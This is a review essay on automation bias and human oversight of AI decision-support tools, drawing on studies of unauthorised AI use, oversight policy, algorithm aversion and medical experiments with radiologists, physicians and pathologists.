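In the United States, Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 health-care staff, half of them administrators. Of these, 40% had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports overall use of 17%, and 15% among doctors. The most common reason was to work faster, though some clinicians cited curiosity. Wolters Kluwer sells AI tools to hospitals, so it has an interest in making unauthorised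 ones look like a widespread problem.

Evidence from police forces is thinner. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) describes a meeting, hosted and partly funded by Microsoft, of leaders from 13 American agencies. It reports that 44% of agencies had trained nobody in AI, but no whole number out of 13 gives 44%, so the figure may be a share of participants instead. Officers were using AI on personal devices without any policy and sometimes acting on its output. Police1 reports that David Norris, a Californian police chief, described early concerns about officers "freelancing" with AI to write reports. In Seattle, the police watchdog cleared a sergeant who had used tools like ChatGPT for emails and internal reports. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) notes that the department had no AI policy of its own.

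People have also used unapproved tools to prepare official records. According to Digital Watch's *AI use by US immigration agents sparks concern*, federal judge Sara Ellis noted that an immigration agent gave ChatGPT a short description and some images before submitting a report. Body-camera footage in the case differed from the written narrative, though that alone does not show that ChatGPT introduced the differences. Blease and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 938 British public-sector professionals, in which 22% said they used generative AI and 45% said they knew of colleagues who did.

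Petersson and colleagues doubt that bans alone will stop this kind of use. Doctors see the benefits at once and believe they are helping their patients, while the risks are delayed and hard to notice. The researchers suggest that hospitals give staff supervised ways to experiment. None of these surveys measured harm to patients or suspects, but they show that makers of general-purpose chatbots can foresee such use.

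### Does frequency make up for severity?

Those who put malicious users first point out that frequent errors do not have to add up to a catastrophe. Kahn and colleagues accept that automation bias does not always end in catastrophe, but they say it makes one more likely. CFR's *DoD's AI Balancing Act* cautions against alarmism about language models causing catastrophic escalation, and warns that extreme scepticism could give less scrupulous rivals an advantage.

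Proponents of equal weight reply that the severity of harm depends on what the operator controls. Keating cites a false AI-assisted intelligence report that led US forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship, and argues that such errors between the United States and China could cause a world war. Kahn also warns of inadvertent escalation. Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* feared "catastrophic miscalculations".

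That reply is persuasive for people close to weapons, but the evidence of frequent use comes mostly from clinics and public offices. Multiplying the number of GPs who use chatbots by the severity of a war would greatly overstate the danger. The case is stronger when it treats the settings separately and relies on many small harms that add up in hospitals and on single grave errors in command posts. An error in a command post would still have to get past every downstream check, and in the case of the Chinese ship, someone caught the error before the boarding.

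## Two other views: the organisation is at fault, or distrust does more harm

People who rank malicious users first and people who give honest operators equal weight both sort harm by the person who causes it. Some legal scholars and social scientists think this is a mistake, because managers, developers and lawmakers decide what the operator can see, how long she has and whether anyone teaches her how the tool fails. Experiments in which people did worse than the software they overruled suggest a different objection, that distrust may do more harm than overtrust.

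### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to an operator who is blamed when a system she barely controlled fails. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Managers had ignored filters that kept clogging, and a clogged filter set off the accident. A valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators shut off the backup pumps because their instruments seemed to show too much water, and nothing in the control room showed them the true level. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a headline.

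Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. At one point the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

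These cases are better evidence about blame than about causes. Elish accepts that the concept does not explain why gaps in accountability arise. The concept also does not fit every accident. When Therac-25 radiation machines gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had traced the fault before the public heard about it.

Elish's examples also involve automation that ran a reactor or an aircraft, whereas a decision-support tool only gives advice. A doctor with the original ECG and twenty minutes to read it has real control over the diagnosis. An officer with a few seconds to approve a target has much less control and is closer to the operators Elish describes.

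### Rules that put a person in charge

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents of this kind. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress that officials can use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

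Green concludes that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches. People accept wrong outputs, overrule right ones and usually cannot tell which is which. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The rules can therefore make things worse by making a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt and by shifting responsibility from the leaders who bought it to the staff who use it. After a wrongful arrest in Detroit, for example, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

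Green also examines a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, provided that the judges exercised their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the program. Green finds this contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to look at it if it must not change any.

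He does not want to leave decisions to the software. He proposes that an agency publish evidence that a tool suits the decision and that staff can oversee it, then win public approval before using it.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call a similar error the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that an algorithm is inflexible and people are flexible, so they add a person and expect the strengths of both. They may instead get the weaknesses of both, such as a slow reviewer who defers to the machine anyway. Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons for including a person, among them correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking legal responsibility and slowing the process down. A reviewer whose job is to take responsibility may not improve accuracy, so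 they want lawmakers to specify the reviewer's role and regulate the whole system.

One of their cases suggests that reviewers can still do a lot of good. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and took money from their wages without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. Still, a review process that gets 44% of fraud accusations wrong is a terrible safeguard.

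Another case shows how much this view overlaps with concern about undertrained operators. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards. The display showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

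He was a competent but naive operator, and better training might have prevented the collision. But the Navy chose the system, the display and the training. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, proposes moving legal liability towards people who make such choices, shaping an AI product without being present when someone uses it.

### Harm when no operator makes a mistake

Almost every accident can be linked to a manager, so blaming the organisation can explain any outcome after the fact. The view is more useful if it predicts harm that a count of operators' errors would miss, and it makes at least three such predictions.

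Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two scholars of international law, argue that targeting software can increase harm even if it is always right and every operator is careful. The laws of war do not require an army to strike every lawful target, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find or attack more targets. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, illustrates how AI changes this by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day.

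At that rate the AI system would produce 18,250 targets a year. If the army struck every target and one civilian died for every ten lawful strikes, civilian deaths would rise from 10 a year to 1,825, although no operator had accepted wrong advice. Better training in how the tool fails would not prevent any of these deaths. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest changing the law instead, for example by presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

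Shereshevsky describes this argument as theoretical and leaves open whether an army fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. In practice, operators may not stay careful at such a pace. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that the speed and scale of AI-planned attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible.

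A second prediction is that operators will miss options the software doesn't show them. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes a targeting system that filters out the alternatives and shows a commander one "best" target. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. A commander who has learned to be sceptical can reject the target on the screen but cannot choose one that the software has hidden. Talbert wants military doctrine to require that systems show competing explanations, alternative targets or their own uncertainty, even when this takes more time. His evidence is mostly reporting and personal experience, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how common it is.

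The third prediction is the easiest to test. If the organisation matters most, similar people using similar tools should make very different numbers of errors under different staffing, deadlines and rules, and retraining them without changing those conditions should do little to reduce errors. Kahn and colleagues made this kind of comparison between the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis missile-defence systems, although the two services differ in many other ways. Individuals matter too, since students in Skitka's flight experiment who worked with the aid under the same conditions differed widely in how many wrong instructions they followed.

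### Abandoning a tool after it errs

Green's evidence that people overrule algorithms badly could support the view, which he rejects, that people should overrule them less. The best-known evidence for that view comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants.

In the first study, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done. Some saw a statistical model make 15 predictions and then saw the true results. Some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. The model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

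People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it and had less confidence in it. Those who saw only the model rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on a five-point scale, against 3.04 in the control group. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The pattern held in all four studies that varied what people saw, including two in which the model had about half the participants' error. Across the five studies, people who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to rely on the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better.

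In these studies, seeing a tool fail made people abandon it even when it was better than they were. Showing operators how a tool fails, an obvious way to reduce overtrust, may therefore lead them to reject a tool that would help them. A follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), offers a partial solution. People were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

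The participants were students and online workers with a few dollars at stake, and they had to choose the model or themselves for a whole set of predictions. They also learned the right answer after each practice prediction. A radiologist may never find out that the software missed a tumour, so she may keep trusting a tool she would have abandoned with better feedback. Experiments have also not always supported the belief that people mistrust algorithms, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Shereshevsky thinks that legal scholars have assumed automation bias in military settings and overlooked aversion, and he cites an experiment in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers.

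### How much the person adds

Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between their own judgement and the model's, but in most workplaces the person sees the tool's advice and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better.

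| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the people | −0.54 |
| The same, when the people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, in tasks that required a choice between set options | −0.27 |

In the experiments reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one group of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people alone were right about fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

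Results varied greatly between experiments, so a hospital cannot use the averages to predict how its tool will perform. It also has to know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better on its patients, whereas the researchers could see which had done better after the experiment.

### The argument for removing the person

The invented example near the start shows why such results lead some people to favour automation over training. The person made 68 errors in 1,000 cases with the tool's help, but the tool alone would have made 50. The person caused more errors by rejecting correct advice than they prevented by rejecting wrong advice.

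In general, let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *w* the share of wrong advice that the person rejects and *r* the share of right advice that she rejects. Under the same assumptions as in the example, she improves on the tool only when

*w* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

For a tool that is right 95% of the time, the person in the example must reject wrong advice more than 19 times as readily as right advice, but she manages a ratio of ten. Training would have to raise the share of wrong advice she rejects from 40% to more than 76% without making her reject any more right advice. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, where the advice was right 75% of the time, participants needed a ratio of three and managed about 1.4. The required ratio rises as tools improve, reaching 99 for a tool that is right 99% of the time.

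But the same formula gives a reason to keep the person. If she goes on accepting and rejecting advice at the same rates, the errors per 1,000 cases are as follows:

| Tool's accuracy | Tool alone | Person with tool |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 46 |
| 95% | 50 | 68 |
| 91% | 90 | 90 |
| 70% | 300 | 208 |

When the tool is less than about 91% accurate, the person reduces its errors. An organisation that removes her is therefore betting that the tool will stay accurate on cases its developer did not test and against opponents who try to fool it. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system watching hotel cameras lost track of a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. An analyst who rewound the footage recognised him by his uneven walk.

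Some writers conclude in favour of machines. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article in which Alex Miller argues for replacing human decision-makers with algorithms. Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves. Price has argued that doctors often won't improve medical AI, while Crootof has warned that autonomous weapons will inevitably make horrific mistakes. EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022), a review of a law article with the same title, discusses a proposal to keep biased decision-makers out of the loop. The reviewer, who has long promoted combining people with AI, objects to excluding people by default.

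More recent work gives removal only limited support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), so more capable AI has not closed that gap. The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

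Vaccaro and colleagues rejected the idea that combining people and AI is a mistake. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed in 2024, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. They suggested giving people and AI the parts of the task that each does better. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, although those studies may have differed in other ways. A hospital could, for example, let software clear the easiest scans on its own and send the rest to radiologists.

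Accuracy is also only one of the nine reasons for including a person in the decision. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) worry about how targeting software affects restraint, and in *Programmed to Obey* they make a moral case against autonomous weapons, so they do not want the software to make the final decision. An experiment that scores answers as right or wrong cannot settle that moral question.

### Where the four views part

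The four views lead to different expectations about what happens when a tool is wrong.

| View | Do professionals follow wrong advice? | Are the errors caught? | How severe is the harm? | Do safeguards work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users first | Less often as AI improves | Usually, by existing institutions | Rarely catastrophic | Yes, standard safety engineering does |
| Equal weight for operators | Often, especially under time pressure | Not reliably, because reviewers can share the same mistake | Small harms add up, and one error near weapons could be catastrophic | Yes, if they cover design and training |
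| Organisation at fault | Yes, when the system leaves them little choice | Not by adding a reviewer without time or authority | Potentially great even when nobody errs | Only if they change the whole system |
| Distrust costs more | Yes, but rejecting good advice can cost more | People's corrections can add more errors than they remove | Missed benefits count as harm too | Dividing the work or automating it may beat training |

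The answers depend on one another. If doctors often follow wrong advice but colleagues catch nearly every resulting error, more training will save few patients, and the case for dealing with malicious users first is stronger. If the colleagues rely on the same software and miss the same errors, a hospital needs an independent check more than a second person's approval. And if doctors reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, a warning that makes them more sceptical could harm more patients than it protects.

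## Medicine: do trained clinicians follow wrong advice?

Medicine is a good place to test whether expertise protects operators, because researchers can give doctors realistic cases and compare their answers with a known diagnosis. In most of these experiments, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate. Experience reduced the effect and in a few small studies removed it. But in the largest trial, of about 106,000 women, radiologists caught more cancers with AI than without it.

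### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system but which the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

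*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a similar test on brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels as an aneurysm. The table shows the results of both studies by reader experience.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | The same scans, with AI |
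|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the aneurysm study, wrong advice had no visible effect on the very experienced readers, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings. In the mammogram study, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These radiologists never read the scans unaided, so some of the gap between the two mammogram columns comes from right suggestions raising the first figure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did have an unaided baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below it.

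The suggestions in the mammogram study were also wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than radiologists would see in a clinic, so the study is a poor guide to total harm. It may not exaggerate how readily a radiologist follows any one wrong suggestion, though, because people tend to check a tool less when it is usually right.

Specific training may matter more than general seniority. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents. Misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on scans that showed cancer, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. But even when the AI was right, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancers, so some of their errors came from inexperience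 at the task.

In these studies the AI mostly gave a wrong answer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when the AI flags nothing. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that outlines suspicious areas. The researchers used the system's real errors rather than planting any, choosing cases that included 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms on scans without cancer.

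On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these scans when using the AI. On the AI's false alarms, they did better with its help, correctly clearing 39% of the scans compared with 21% unaided, possibly because the system printed a suspicion score beside each area it outlined. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy scan on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so after the system scored its outlines at 35 or less out of 100.

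These experienced readers resisted commission errors but still made many omission errors. Readers can inspect and reject a false alarm, but when the tool misses a cancer, the image looks like the healthy ones. The researchers suggest that makers focus on reducing missed cancers, though without adding prompts, because readers took 34 seconds on scans with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on scans with none.

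Doctors may follow wrong advice from a human expert as readily as from a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Telling doctors to distrust machines might therefore address only part of the problem.

### Doctors using language models

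A radiologist can look again at the area a program has outlined, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis is harder because it takes much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors who had studied AI could check a chatbot's diagnoses.

The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers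 Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given flawed advice. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages probably understate the effect of the flawed advice, because half of the second group's advice was sound.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, which might have done even worse, so the training may still have helped. It also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

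In a more recent experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded each doctor's answer before showing the advice, which allows the stricter count of over-reliance described near the start. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone and, after each answer, saw the choice made by CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. The wrong advice came from CORA's own errors. The doctor judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's choice and could then change the original answer.

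Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than without it. But when a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the citations made a large difference:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Doctor was right and CORA wrong | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 23 decisions | 8 (35%) |
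| None supports CORA's answer | 25 decisions | 23 (92%) |

The citations also helped doctors accept good advice. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched in 77% of cases if a citation seemed to support CORA and in 34% if none did. Doctors were using the citations as evidence, as they should, but a passage about the right disease or drug could seem to support an answer that it didn't establish.

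Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with persuasive citations may have been harder in other ways. The crucial comparison rests on only 48 decisions. Because every doctor answered alone first and then reconsidered, some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

Other trials suggest that doctors fail to use much of the good advice they receive. In the trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested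 none of these explanations.

Later results are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh's group, in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Doctors working with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. These results favour the view that distrusting AI does harm, but they do not show what would happen to patients if the doctor were removed.

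Written cases leave out colleagues, follow-up visits and the patient in the room. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught the fabrications and made fewer errors overall with its help. The trial asked them about fabrications, which may have made them more watchful than usual.

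Evidence from working clinics is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist appointments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's reports from the notes of those who had not. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it is little evidence of what doctors did in the few cases in which a report was wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that in Kenyan primary care clinics, 67 of 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final records.

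### Automation bias and anchoring under time pressure

Advice can also shift a judgement without replacing it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measures this shift, called anchoring, separately from automation bias. Anchoring is the pull of the AI's number on a person's final estimate, whether or not the number is right. The study counts automation bias when someone who was right without the AI becomes wrong after seeing its wrong advice.

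Their participants were 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The researchers used a working model and planted no errors. The images came from several sources, including some unlike those the model had learned from, and it performed poorly on about half of the images.

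The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, because below that level a common genetic test can miss a mutation. In 67 of 560 assessments, participants changed their estimate from one side of this threshold to the other to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. A tool can therefore improve average accuracy while introducing more errors than it corrects at a threshold that affects decisions.

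The 38 harmful changes amount to 7% of all assessments, close to the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often such changes happen by chance.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a formula in which the final estimate depends on the person's first estimate and the AI's:

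final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% and then sees an AI estimate of 40%. Leaving out the constant, the formula gives 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. The pathologist has moved only partway toward the AI's estimate, but that is enough to put the sample above the 25% line. If the true figure is 20%, the resulting decision is wrong.

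Anchoring on advice can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates often gives a better answer than either one. If the adviser is as good as the person, it can make sense to give the advice about half the weight. A well-calibrated pathologist would give the AI much less weight on images it handles badly. The participants did give it less weight when it was inaccurate, but it still influenced their answers.

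Automation bias occurred in 19 cases both with and without time pressure. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference is only suggestive. The evidence on anchoring is firmer because it uses all the assessments. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, and a separate measure of reliance also rose significantly. However, a ten-second countdown only crudely reproduces the pressure of a long list of waiting patients.

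More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A doctor's confidence in an AI-assisted answer may therefore be a poor sign that the doctor has checked it.

### Where AI support helps

The best evidence in AI's favour comes from a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

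The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

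AI can raise sensitivity in Sweden even though it cut sensitivity sharply in the British eye-tracking study, because the British researchers chose many cases that the AI had missed, and such cases are much rarer in practice. Suppose an AI system fails to flag one cancer in ten, and readers catch 32 percentage points fewer of those cancers than they would alone, the drop that Taib and colleagues found. Those misses lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. Overall sensitivity still rises if the readers' detection rate for the cancers that the system does flag increases by more than 3.6 points.

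The two results are therefore compatible, and a successful trial does not show that radiologists resist automation bias. The Swedish trial compared whole procedures, so it cannot separate cancers that radiologists missed because of the AI from those they would have missed anyway. It did show that any misses caused by the AI did not outweigh the benefits. The trial tested one system in one country and did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

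The scoping review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, studied when these tools help. They screened 5,850 articles and found 45 relevant studies, with mixed results. Experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, though not in every study. Explanations of the AI's reasoning can increase trust, including trust in wrong recommendations. Clinicians' existing attitudes to AI also affect whether they accept its advice. Jackson and colleagues conclude that research should aim for appropriate trust, which is close to what Lee and See call calibration, rather than greater trust in general.

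The finding on experience fits Goddard's review, in which novices gained most from the tools but were also more prone to automation bias. Restricting a tool to senior doctors would therefore avoid some errors but give up much of the benefit.

### Do results from laypeople apply to experts?

Much of the research on automation bias used students or online workers, who may behave differently from a doctor with a patient. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies from several fields and found nine with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Five of the studies that found it had recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others had given experts a task unrelated to their job. Where experts did their real task, three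 studies found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and the four studies that found none had all used experts in this way. (The three groups with evidence add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

Online workers earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if an imaginary defendant reoffends. If that explains why they accept wrong advice, their error rates are weak evidence of how doctors or intelligence analysts would behave. The same doubt applies to safeguards, since a screen that makes a bored participant stop and think may do nothing for a doctor who is already thinking hard, or may only slow her down.

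The survey leaves the question open because the studies differed in more than their participants. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to predict future events, which are harder to check than a tumour on a scan. The medical experiments, most clearly the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, also show that experts doing familiar work can follow wrong advice very often. Still, radiologists in an experiment share a limitation with the online workers, because they know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Results from lay samples are best used to identify possible errors, and studies of professionals to estimate how common those errors are.

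However, the operators are sometimes members of the public, because many people ask chatbots about their own symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used any sources they liked.

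When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in only about a third. The models alone chose the right course of action about 56% of the time, and people using them about 44%. People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always recognise the right suggestion when it appeared. This failure differs from automation bias because an operator can get a bad result from a good model without misjudging its reliability. Doctors know better which symptoms matter, but the gap between GPT-4 alone and doctors using GPT-4 suggests that expertise does not entirely remove the problem. The three models date from 2024. Newer models' questions may be better, but a test that supplies a complete,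 well-written case would not show whether they are.

### Loss of skill

All these studies measured decisions made with a tool. Using a tool for months might also make doctors worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), on colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the video as the doctor works. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

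Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their four centres in Poland introduced such a system. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). If the patients were similar, that is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 unassisted procedures.

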